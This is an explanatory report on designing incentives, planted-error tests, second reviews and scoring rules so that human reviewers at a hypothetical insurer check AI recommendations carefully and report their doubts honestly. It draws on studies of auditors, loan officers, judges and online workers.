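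Pooling results across reviewers gives a precise estimate much sooner. If the insurer's ten reviewers together catch 210 of 260 planted errors in a quarter, the confidence interval for their catch rate narrows to roughly 75% to 85%, which is precise enough to compare the team before and after a large change in workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a similar study that used planted images and found that screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when their workload was high. Shorter turns at the screen might reduce that decline more than a warning to the lowest scorer would.

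### Second reviews

In a second review, another person independently re-examines a random sample of past decisions. The cases are real, so nobody can recognise a test, and the review reveals wrongful overrides as well as missed errors. Ideally, the second reviewer decides without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the AI's recommendation, since either could sway the result. A disagreement doesn't prove that the first reviewer was wrong, so a third person should settle the doubtful cases.

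The disadvantage of a random sample is that it contains few errors. If the insurer re-examined 20% of one reviewer's claims, it would cover 260 in a quarter, of which only about 13 would have started with a wrong recommendation. Planting errors in 2% of cases provides twice as many. However, the second review would also include 247 correct recommendations, about which planted errors alone give no information. A careful reviewer would have overturned about five of them.

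The best evidence on second reviews comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

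The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system, which had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Plants no longer chose their auditors.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Re-checks.** Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
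- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For comparison, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

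Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the re-checks. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because re-checks do little if auditors still gain clients by being lenient, and higher pay does little if nobody verifies the work. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

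An insurer can copy most of the Gujarat design by assigning claims at random, keeping reviewers' pay independent of the managers who want quick approvals, and re-examining a sample without notice. It shouldn't expect an 80% improvement, because the Gujarat auditors were often inventing numbers to please a client, which is worse than approving a file unread, and because a pollution reading is easier to verify than a judgment about a claim.

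### Trust and consent

Secret tests would be a poor incentive, because reviewers can't respond to a bonus or a re-check they don't know about. They need to know that the tests exist and how often they happen, but not which cases are tests. Airport screeners know that planted images measure their performance, and the auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five.

Consent is more difficult. An employee who might lose the job by refusing hasn't freely consented by signing a form. It would mean more to let staff or their representatives help decide how often tests happen, who sees individual scores and how long the organisation keeps them. Reviewers should also be able to contest a result, since some planted errors will turn out to be defensible decisions. Customers have an interest too, because tests on live claims can delay their payments.

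How the scores are used probably affects trust more than the tests themselves. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. The Gujarat researchers introduced consequences gradually. In the first year, accuracy had no stated effect on pay. Before it did, the researchers showed each auditor how the pay formula worked by applying it to their first-year readings. The insurer could start the same way, planting errors for several months, giving each reviewer private feedback and publishing only the team's results. It would then know how noisy the scores were before anyone's pay depended on them.

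## Paying for correct challenges

Bonuses for planted errors pay reviewers to find mistakes the organisation inserted itself. Many employers would rather pay for challenges to real recommendations, because these prevent real losses. But under several of the most obvious schemes for doing so, reviewers can collect the bonus without reading a file.

### Five things a bonus can reward

The table applies five possible bonuses to the hypothetical insurer, where 5% of recommendations are wrong.

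| Bonus for | Cheapest way to earn it | What the insurer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each override | Reject claims unread | An average loss of $375 on each claim rejected |
| Each override that proves right | Reject claims unread and collect on the 5% that were wrong | The same loss |
| Working independently | Open the file, wait, and enter the AI's answer | The AI's accuracy at a higher price |
| Each correct final decision | Accept claims unread | The AI's accuracy at a higher price |
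| Improvement over the AI's own result | Keep quiet about a fault that recurs, and catch it every week | Real savings, but the fault stays |

On average, rejecting a random claim prevents $100 in errors but causes $475 in wrongful overrides, a net loss of $375. Paying only for correct overrides still rewards rejecting everything, because a reviewer who does so is sometimes right by accident and loses nothing when wrong.

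If the insurer also deducts money for wrongful overrides, rejecting average claims without reading them is no longer profitable. The bonus then measures improvement over the AI. Correct overrides raise it, wrongful overrides lower it, and accepted recommendations leave it unchanged because the AI alone would have produced the same result.

### Paying a share of the savings

The insurer could pay reviewers a share of the money their overrides save. At the average error rate, a check saves a net $70.50, not counting the reviewer's time. A reviewer who values the effort of a check at $9 would need about 13% of that saving, so the insurer would pay an average of $9 a claim. The insurer would have to spend about $416 a claim on accuracy pay to get the same check.

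A share of the savings depends on what the AI recommended as well as on whether the final decision was right. The proofs by Yin and colleagues about the rising cost of accuracy pay cover only payments that depend on the final decision alone, so they don't apply here. But the payment for each error caught still has to grow as errors become rarer, so planted errors provide a steadier reward when real ones are very rare.

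On moderately complex claims, where 4% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves a net $54.40. If reviewers have to make up the nine minutes a check takes, they need about 17% of the saving to make checking worthwhile. If the insurer allows time for the check, leaving only 50 cents' worth of tedium, 1% is enough. At 1%, a correct override earns the reviewer $20 and a wrongful one costs the reviewer $5. Those amounts are in the same proportion as the insurer's losses, so both the reviewer and the insurer gain from an override whenever the AI is more than 20% likely to be wrong.

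The scheme is cheap to run because only overrides need a second review. If reviewers check all the unusual and moderately complex claims, the team will produce about 45 overrides a week.

The scheme still has loopholes. A flat $20 payment encourages trivial corrections, so the insurer should set a minimum amount by which an override must change the settlement. It should also assign claims at random, or reviewers will pick the kinds that the AI often gets wrong. On unusual claims, where 35% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation without reading the claim would earn about $3.75 a claim, compared with about $5.50 for checking. Requiring reviewers to state the right settlement would stop them from being paid for rejecting recommendations unread. A reviewer who reports a recurring fault loses the income from catching it in future claims, so the insurer should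 pay more for the report than the reviewer would earn from those catches.

### An experiment with three pay schemes

There is little evidence on how people respond to such bonuses. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. Holstein and colleagues are among the few who have compared bonus designs directly.

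In one experiment, 180 people recruited online had five minutes to identify what was in 30 distorted photographs. Earlier results suggested that people would do better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest. Participants saw each image with the AI's answer, its confidence and any bonus on offer. They could accept the answer or solve the image themselves by choosing from 16 categories on a new screen that did not show the AI's answer.

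Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80:

- **No bonus.** Every correct answer earned 6p.
- **Bonus on every image.** A correct answer earned 3p, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
- **Targeted bonus.** A correct answer earned 3p, plus 6p for solving the image, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
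|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where they were about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI's answer accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Image "solved" with the AI's own answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

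Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers without trying. With the targeted bonus, they accepted 10% of the AI's answers on images that carried a bonus and 45% on the others, so they clearly noticed which images carried it.

Much of the extra "independent" work produced the answer the AI had already given. Some of this was honest agreement, since people did it 17.3% of the time even with nothing to gain. But some participants said they did it for the money. One wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even when the AI was right. The scheme paid the bonus for any correct answer entered on the second screen, including a copied one. The insurer could avoid this by paying only for corrections.

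The gains in accuracy are less certain than the fall in acceptance, which is far too large for chance to explain. Holstein and colleagues report even the one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, using tests that gave more weight to participants who were measured more precisely. But the standardised effects are only about 0.1, and in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The seven-point gain where people were stronger has a standardised effect of 0.25, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in six.

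Holstein and colleagues argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort to the right images. The evidence for this is weak, because the group offered the targeted bonus was more accurate than the group without bonuses both on images with a bonus (by 1.3 points) and on images without one (by 1.0 point). The AI's confidence was probably also an imperfect guide to where people would do better.

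Participants also finished fewer images with the targeted bonus. They reported a higher mental load, which statistically accounted for about a quarter of the drop. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives roughly 15 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with a bonus on every image. An employer with a long queue of low-stakes cases might reasonably prefer either of the other schemes, while an insurer that loses $2,000 on each uncaught error would care more about accuracy.

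### Bonuses for final accuracy

Paying more for accurate work has had mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. Some workers had help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers offered some groups an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

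Among workers with no AI help, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely statistically significant. Since these workers never saw the fact-checker's answers, the bonus can't have made them more willing to challenge it. Those sentences were probably harder, and extra effort may have helped more on them.

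The bonus didn't reduce overreliance among workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the AI was wrong, they still did significantly worse than unaided workers offered the same bonus. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The bonus also slowed people down.

The 80% threshold may have been part of the problem. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching it after six ratings, but only a 9% chance after 30. The rule gave average workers a reason to stop early and little reward to those who improved but stayed below 80%. A payment that rises with each improvement avoids this weakness.

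Paying people for accuracy had a clearer effect in experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to the AI, this raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Participants with money at stake also consulted the AI less often when they had the choice.

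In the first of those three experiments, people without the AI got 28% right without stakes and 33% with stakes. The money therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. This experiment and the one by Jain and colleagues both suggest that a reviewer who finds the AI convincing will often follow it even when mistakes are expensive.

### Repayment bonuses and AI explanations

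A bonus can also make people less willing to find out how an AI reached its recommendation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), carried by Recruiting News Network, describes an experiment from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) in which 2,512 participants acted as loan officers making loan decisions. The study's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), lists the online panel Prolific as the planned source of participants.

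Participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers seeking real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The AI predicted a risk of default below 10% for one borrower and above 90% for the other. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both. Many could first choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction.

According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, one group received a fixed 50-cent bonus and the other received $1 if the loan was repaid. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that, overall, about 80% of people chose to see the prediction and about 45% chose to see the explanation.

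When the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared, which suggests the participants weren't simply saving time. Explanations showing that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower made people more likely to override it. Chan concludes that people with money at stake preferred not to know, because knowing would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

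This is a version of the problem with two-part jobs. The repayment bonus rewarded reviewers for predicting defaults but not for noticing discrimination. An employer that wants both could show the explanation to every reviewer automatically, or have someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment check for discrimination.

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also misjudge when explanations are useful. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI had rated high-risk, possibly because of a gap in employment. After they learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate, they were willing to pay 25.6% less for an explanation. The explanation had become more valuable, because it would have revealed whether the AI had misread the gap. When the researchers explained this reasoning, participants were willing to pay 23.7% more.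 A short lesson may therefore correct this misjudgment when a bonus can't.

An employer shouldn't pay reviewers just for opening the AI's explanations. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

### Outcomes that arrive late

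A loan may take months to default, and a bonus paid months after the work is a weaker incentive. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) measured how much weaker in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, an experiment with working loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged real past applications without AI, and the researchers already knew which of the approved loans had defaulted. In some sessions, officers had to spend part of a small allowance to open sections of the file, so the researchers could see how much effort they put into checking.

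Officers who earned money for good loans and lost money for defaults checked more carefully. Their loans were more profitable than those of officers with weaker incentives, by up to 3.5% of the median loan size. Paying the bonus three months later cut the measures of checking effort by 5% to 14%. The delay also reduced the harm from a different scheme that paid officers for every loan they approved.

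The insurer should therefore pay soon after a second review, perhaps within two weeks, rather than wait for complaints or court cases. The second reviewer should judge what the evidence supported at the time, which also makes the bonus depend less on luck. Later outcomes can still help check whether the second reviewers were right.

If deductions can't take a bonus below zero, a reviewer with nothing saved up risks no money by making doubtful overrides. Cole and colleagues gave some loan officers an initial 200 rupees, which they could lose through bad decisions. These officers checked more and lent more cautiously, but the effect on profit was moderate. The insurer could likewise put a small balance in each reviewer's account at the start of each quarter and carry any losses forward.

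Officers paid for each approval also rated the same loans as less risky, although the ratings had no effect on their pay. An insurer shouldn't rely on reviewers' own risk ratings to decide which claims carry a bonus or whether the scheme is working.

### Team bonuses and recognition

A team bonus gives reviewers a reason to share what they know about the AI's faults, and a team's results are less noisy than one person's. But each member receives only a fraction of the reward for their own work. To give each of ten reviewers $20 for a correct override, the insurer would have to pay the team $200. If it paid the team $20 instead, each reviewer would earn $2 for a correct override, whether they or a colleague made it.

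The insurer could pay individuals for correct overrides and give the team a smaller bonus for its pooled catch rate. Colleagues can also help without sharing a bonus. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Shaw and others in which workers who were paid judged more accurately when they were also asked to consider how their peers would respond.

Recognition costs less than either kind of bonus, and some evidence suggests that simply asking reviewers to think critically can help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Cole and colleagues also found that career concerns strongly influenced how carefully officers checked, so a manager who promotes the fastest reviewers will weaken any message about careful work.

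Recognition can be gamed too. If managers invite nominations, they will mostly hear about dramatic catches. They could instead pick files at random and praise the best-reasoned reviews.

### Trying a scheme on half the team

The insurer can test the $20 bonus and $5 deduction on five of its ten reviewers before paying everyone. Holstein and colleagues recommend telling workers how a scheme decides which cases carry a bonus and involving them in its design. A trial could then run as follows:

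1. **Give all ten reviewers time to check.** Each needs about six extra hours a week for 10 unusual and 30 moderately complex claims. If only the bonus group got the time, the insurer couldn't tell whether time or money had made the difference.
2. **Calculate the bonuses for a month without paying them.** The insurer should read the overrides of whoever would have earned the most. If they are trivial or lucky, it needs to change the formula.
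3. **Choose five reviewers by lot and start paying.** All ten should receive randomly assigned claims. After a quarter, the groups swap, so everyone has the same chance to earn the bonus. Habits may carry over after the swap, which makes the first quarter the cleaner comparison.
4. **Judge success only on the planned date.** The main measure should be net savings after the cost of bonuses, checking time and second reviews. Catch rates vary from week to week, and a manager who looks often enough will eventually see a good result.

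The trial can detect only large effects. If the insurer puts all its planted errors in the claims that reviewers are supposed to check, each group of five will see about 130 of these errors in a quarter. The difference between the groups' catch rates will have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the trial would detect a rise from 60% to 80% but not a rise of five points.

Harm is a reason to stop early. The insurer should write down its stopping rules before the first payment, for example:

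- Fewer than one in five overrides, the break-even share, proves right over four weeks in either group of claims.
- Reviewers repeatedly reject claims too quickly to have read them.
- The backlog exceeds one week's work, or customers start waiting longer than the law or their policy allows.

If the insurer stops the trial, it should still pay reviewers what they have earned under the published rules, unless they cheated. If it doesn't, they will have little reason to trust the next scheme.

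If the group without the bonus improves almost as much as the group with it, the insurer should keep the extra checking time and drop the bonus. If the bonus does help, the insurer should repeat the trial when the AI or the team changes substantially. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided workers' accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained experience, and AI assistance, which had helped earlier, no longer made a clear difference.

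## Rewarding honest statements of uncertainty

A bonus for correct overrides pays only reviewers who disagree with the AI, but many useful doubts are too weak to make a reviewer disagree. A reviewer who thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong still thinks it is probably right, and may well accept it. But the hypothetical insurer loses four times as much on an uncaught error as on a wrongful override, so it would want that reviewer to override the recommendation, or at least ask for a second opinion. If the reviewer accepts it without mentioning the doubt, the insurer never learns of the doubt.

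### Why people hide doubt

People tend to take confidence as a sign of competence. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, a set of six studies, found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, and behaved in ways that made them look competent. Wanting status also made people more overconfident.

Advisers don't always lose respect when they express doubt. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, people rated advice that included probabilities or ranges at least as highly as certain advice. The exception was when an adviser appeared confident and then added "probably". In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared forecasts with and without a confidence interval. In all but one of the studies that offered a choice between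 the adviser's forecast and the participant's own, participants leaned more towards the adviser's when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always significant.

A reviewer may therefore look better writing "30% likely to be wrong" than writing "I'm not sure". But these participants were judging a piece of advice, and a manager deciding on a promotion may be less generous.

### How concern for reputation distorts advice

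Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who receives private information, makes a report and wants to look well informed. An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and judges the expert's ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in nearly all versions of this situation, the expert has an incentive not to be fully honest.

Their simplest example applies well to a reviewer. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer who reads the file can tell whether it is right 90% of the time. On one claim, the reviewer's reading points to an error. This raises the chance of an error from 5% to 32%, enough to make an override worthwhile for the insurer. But the recommendation is still 68% likely to be right, so a reviewer who wants to be proved right will agree with it. In this example, honest reporting fails whenever the expected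 answer is more likely to be right than the reviewer's own reading, as happens when the AI is good.

Letting the reviewer state a probability doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) analyses a case in which an expert may send any message, but at most two messages end up with distinct meanings. The expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. Reviewers might therefore enter only two numbers in a probability field, one for "fine" and one for "wrong".

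Experts usually bias their reports towards the expected answer, because an extreme report suggests poor information. The bias can reverse when experts know how good they are. Better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so an expert can look better by exaggerating if the evaluator expects honesty. The bias may also change with experience. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to appear to learn quickly. The manager exaggerates new information at first, but later becomes unwilling to change course in response to it. A new reviewer might therefore overstate doubts that a long-serving colleague would suppress.

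*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the reputation model in a laboratory. Participants often misreported what they knew, even where the theory allowed honesty. They were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, as the model predicts. The evaluators did worse than the theory assumes and had trouble working out how the people they were judging behaved. A manager who believes that staff would never slant their reports may be misjudging them in a similar way.

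In these models, the evaluator always learns the truth, but at the insurer hardly anybody re-examines an accepted claim. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) considers a similar situation, in which safe advice produces no evidence about the adviser's ability, while risky advice can visibly succeed or fail. The evaluator judges risky advice by the average confidence of everyone who gives it. An adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend the risk falls below that average, so they expect to lose reputation and give safe advice instead, even if the risk is worth taking.

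Seniority may not make reviewers more candid. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an organisation acts more often on risky advice from experts it respects, which makes their failures more visible, so these experts need stronger evidence before giving such advice. An insurer shouldn't assume that its most respected reviewers are its frankest. Second reviews of randomly chosen acceptances help because they provide evidence about decisions to agree with the AI, too.

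### When reputation pushes people away from the AI

Managers can compare a reviewer's judgment with the AI's recommendation, which can make disagreement attractive. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who know whether they are more accurate than an algorithm whose output the manager can see. Ideally, only the more accurate workers would override the algorithm. But an override would then prove skill, so everyone would want to override. The less accurate workers therefore sometimes override a better algorithm to avoid looking replaceable.

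In Weitzner's numerical example, skilled workers, who make up half the workforce, are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and less skilled workers 55%. Less skilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Overall accuracy is 58.5%, lower than the algorithm's alone. If everybody used the algorithm as the manager wanted, accuracy would be 61%.

Each of the obvious remedies has a drawback. Hiding the recommendation from the manager would remove the comparison, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output. Showing the recommendation to workers only after they have committed to an answer makes them honest but wastes the algorithm's information. A long-term wage that ignores performance would also remove the motive to show off, though it might attract weaker applicants. The model best suits important decisions that a worker makes rarely,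 because a manager who sees many results soon learns who is skilled. But that learning may be slow in practice, since a manager using planted errors could need about two years to reliably distinguish one insurance reviewer from another.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found this kind of behaviour among real workers. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job platform, to categorise 50 blurred images. They chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist scored them, and the scores affected who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

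| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at choosing when to switch. This happened even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time with the same AI. Telling some workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform didn't help either.

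Their fear had some basis. When Almog asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy and their own. His model shows what such a penalty does. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and *p* the worker's confidence in the first answer. A worker judged on accuracy alone switches when

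*p* ≤ κ

and one who also expects a penalty λ for each switch does so when

*p* ≤ κ − λ

With κ at 85% and λ at about a third, a worker would keep their own answer whenever they thought it was more than about 52% likely to be right. If the employer rewards AI use instead, λ is negative, and workers switch to the AI's answer even when they have good reason to trust their own more. Accuracy falls in both cases, so setting a target for AI use doesn't solve the problem of workers being embarrassed to use it.

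Workers also chose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When Almog told them that the feedback would reveal whether they were heavy users of AI, the share who picked confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. But he had also reminded them that heavy use might worry future employers, which may have inflated the increase.

People also have motives other than money. In Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people did a similar task for a bonus that depended only on accuracy and luck. Half of them knew that a researcher would review their AI use with them on a short video call. This half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, although the researcher's opinion couldn't affect their pay.

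### When reputation pushes people towards the AI

An AI recommendation can also give people an excuse if their decision turns out badly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if a defendant commits a crime after they followed a recommendation, which an earlier version of the paper (Albright, 2024) called "reputational cover". The data fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as judges trusting the recommendation.

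Judges may also follow an algorithm more closely when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

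The direction therefore depends on what other people can see and which mistakes they punish. Almog's workers switched less because they expected the specialist to hold switching against them. The judges risked public anger over a visible crime, so they may have valued a recommendation they could point to. An insurer could create both pressures. A dashboard that ranks reviewers by how often they agree with the AI might encourage needless overrides on small claims, while named complaints about wrongful overrides might discourage justified ones on large claims.

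### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability earns the most on average. The squared-error rule is a common one. The reviewer states a probability *r* that the recommendation is wrong. The outcome *y* is 1 if it turns out to be wrong and 0 if it turns out to be right. The insurer then pays

$10 × (1 − (*y* − *r*)²)

Suppose the reviewer really believes the chance of an error is 30%. The table compares this rule with one that uses the absolute error, the distance between *y* and *r*.

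| Reported chance of error | Squared error: pay if the AI is wrong | Squared error: pay if the AI is right | Squared error: average pay | Absolute error: average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 30% | $5.10 | $9.10 | $7.90 | $5.80 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $5.00 |

The reviewer earns the most by reporting honestly when the payment is based on squared error, but when it is based on absolute error, the reviewer earns $1.20 more by claiming to have no doubt than by reporting honestly. The absolute rule looks fair, so a manager could easily adopt it without noticing that it pays for false certainty.

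The algebra shows why. If the true probability is *p*, average pay under squared error is

$10 × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²)

The reviewer controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*. Under absolute error, average pay is

$10 × (1 − *p* − *r*(1 − 2*p*))

This falls steadily as *r* rises whenever *p* is below 50%, so every such doubt is reported as zero. The rule therefore reduces the probability field to a choice between two answers.

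### Where scoring rules fall short

Squared error penalizes small distortions very lightly. A reviewer who reports a 20% chance of error but believes it is 30% loses only 10 cents on average, and one who reports zero on a routine claim with a 0.5% chance of error loses about a fortieth of a cent. A logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what happened, penalizes false certainty much more. But the penalty for reporting 0% on a recommendation that proved wrong would be unlimited, so the form would have to exclude 0% and 100%.

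When errors are rare, a reviewer can also earn a high score without checking anything. At an average error rate of 5%, a reviewer who reads nothing and always reports 5% earns about $9.53 a claim. One who checks every file, catching 80% of errors and wrongly suspecting 2% of correct recommendations, can earn about $9.77. The extra 25 cents doesn't cover $9 of effort, or even the 50 cents' worth of tedium that remains if the insurer allows time for checking. On unusual claims, where 35% of recommendations are wrong, a check adds about $1.52. With time allowed, the $10 rule gives reviewers enough reason to check unusual claims, but elsewhere it can reward honest reports without making it worthwhile to check.

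The insurer can avoid paying $9.53 for nothing by subtracting from each payment what a constant report of 5% would have earned. The reviewer can't influence the amount subtracted, so the incentive to be honest doesn't change. Some payments can then be negative, so the insurer would have to settle them against a running balance.

Risk aversion also distorts reports. Reporting 50% guarantees $7.50, while an honest report of 30% pays either $5.10 or $9.10. A cautious reviewer may accept slightly lower average pay for a safer income. For example, someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment would report about 35%. One solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a payment of $9.10 becomes a 91% chance of $10. A reviewer who only wants the best chance of winning should then be honest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a similar lottery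 in their fact-checking experiment.

Finally, the insurer can score a reviewer's stated doubt only on claims it re-examines. If it re-examines only claims with a stated doubt above 20%, a reviewer can avoid being scored by writing 19%. The insurer should therefore choose claims at random, regardless of the stated doubt, and hide that figure from the second reviewer. Even then, the payment rewards reviewers for predicting the second reviewer's decision, so an honest dissenter will lose money if second reviewers share the AI's mistakes.

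### Recording doubt and acting on it

An insurer could introduce the system in four steps:

1. Add a field for the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and require it for acceptances and overrides alike. The scale needs several low values, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, because a check becomes worthwhile at an error rate of only about 1.2%.
2. Ask for a named reason when the doubt is above, say, 10%. The reviewer might choose between a missing document, evidence that contradicts the recommendation and an unfamiliar kind of claim. A missing document calls for a phone call and an unfamiliar claim for a specialist.
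3. Give doubtful claims more time. If the stated chance of error is 20% or more, the claim should go to a colleague or stay with the reviewer without counting against the quota.
4. Show reviewers periodically how often they were right at each level of doubt.

The extra time matters more than the scoring rule. Suppose an honest report of 30% means nine more minutes of unpaid work, which the reviewer values at $9. Reporting zero instead costs the reviewer 90 cents on average, so the reviewer will report zero. A second check on such a claim is worth about $460 to the insurer, provided the colleague who does it is as good as a normal careful reviewer and doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Reviewers may also exaggerate their doubts if the extra time becomes a welcome break, and the insurer should watch for this too.

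Feedback on how well a reviewer's stated doubts match the actual error rate requires many cases. Suppose a reviewer has reported a 30% chance of error on 30 claims that the insurer later re-examined. If 15 of the recommendations were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 69%, so the reviewer has probably been too trusting. If 12 were wrong, the interval runs from about 23% to 59%, and the reviewer may be perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who reports a doubt of about 30% on one claim in 20 would collect only 13 such cases a quarter if the insurer re-examined a fifth of all claims. As with planted errors, pooled results for the team would become informative much sooner.

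Feedback might make reviewers better calibrated, but the reanalysis of 74 experiments on people working with AI found only tentative signs that it helps. In a simpler version of the laboratory test by Meloso and colleagues, participants facing computerised evaluators learned to respond in the way that served them best. Such learning should favour honesty if the scoring rule is good, but practice under a bad rule will teach people to misreport more skilfully.

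The gain in accuracy may also be modest, since correcting people's overconfidence in the fact-checking experiment would have added less than two percentage points. Calibrated doubts may be more useful for deciding which claims deserve a second look. The insurer could test this by giving feedback to half the team for two quarters and comparing the groups' scores.

### Honesty about using AI

Employees can also mislead their employer by overstating or understating how much they used AI. Almog cites an experiment in which people who used AI at work faced penalties, a study in which physicians thought less of colleagues who relied on generative AI, and a university survey in which people under-reported their use.

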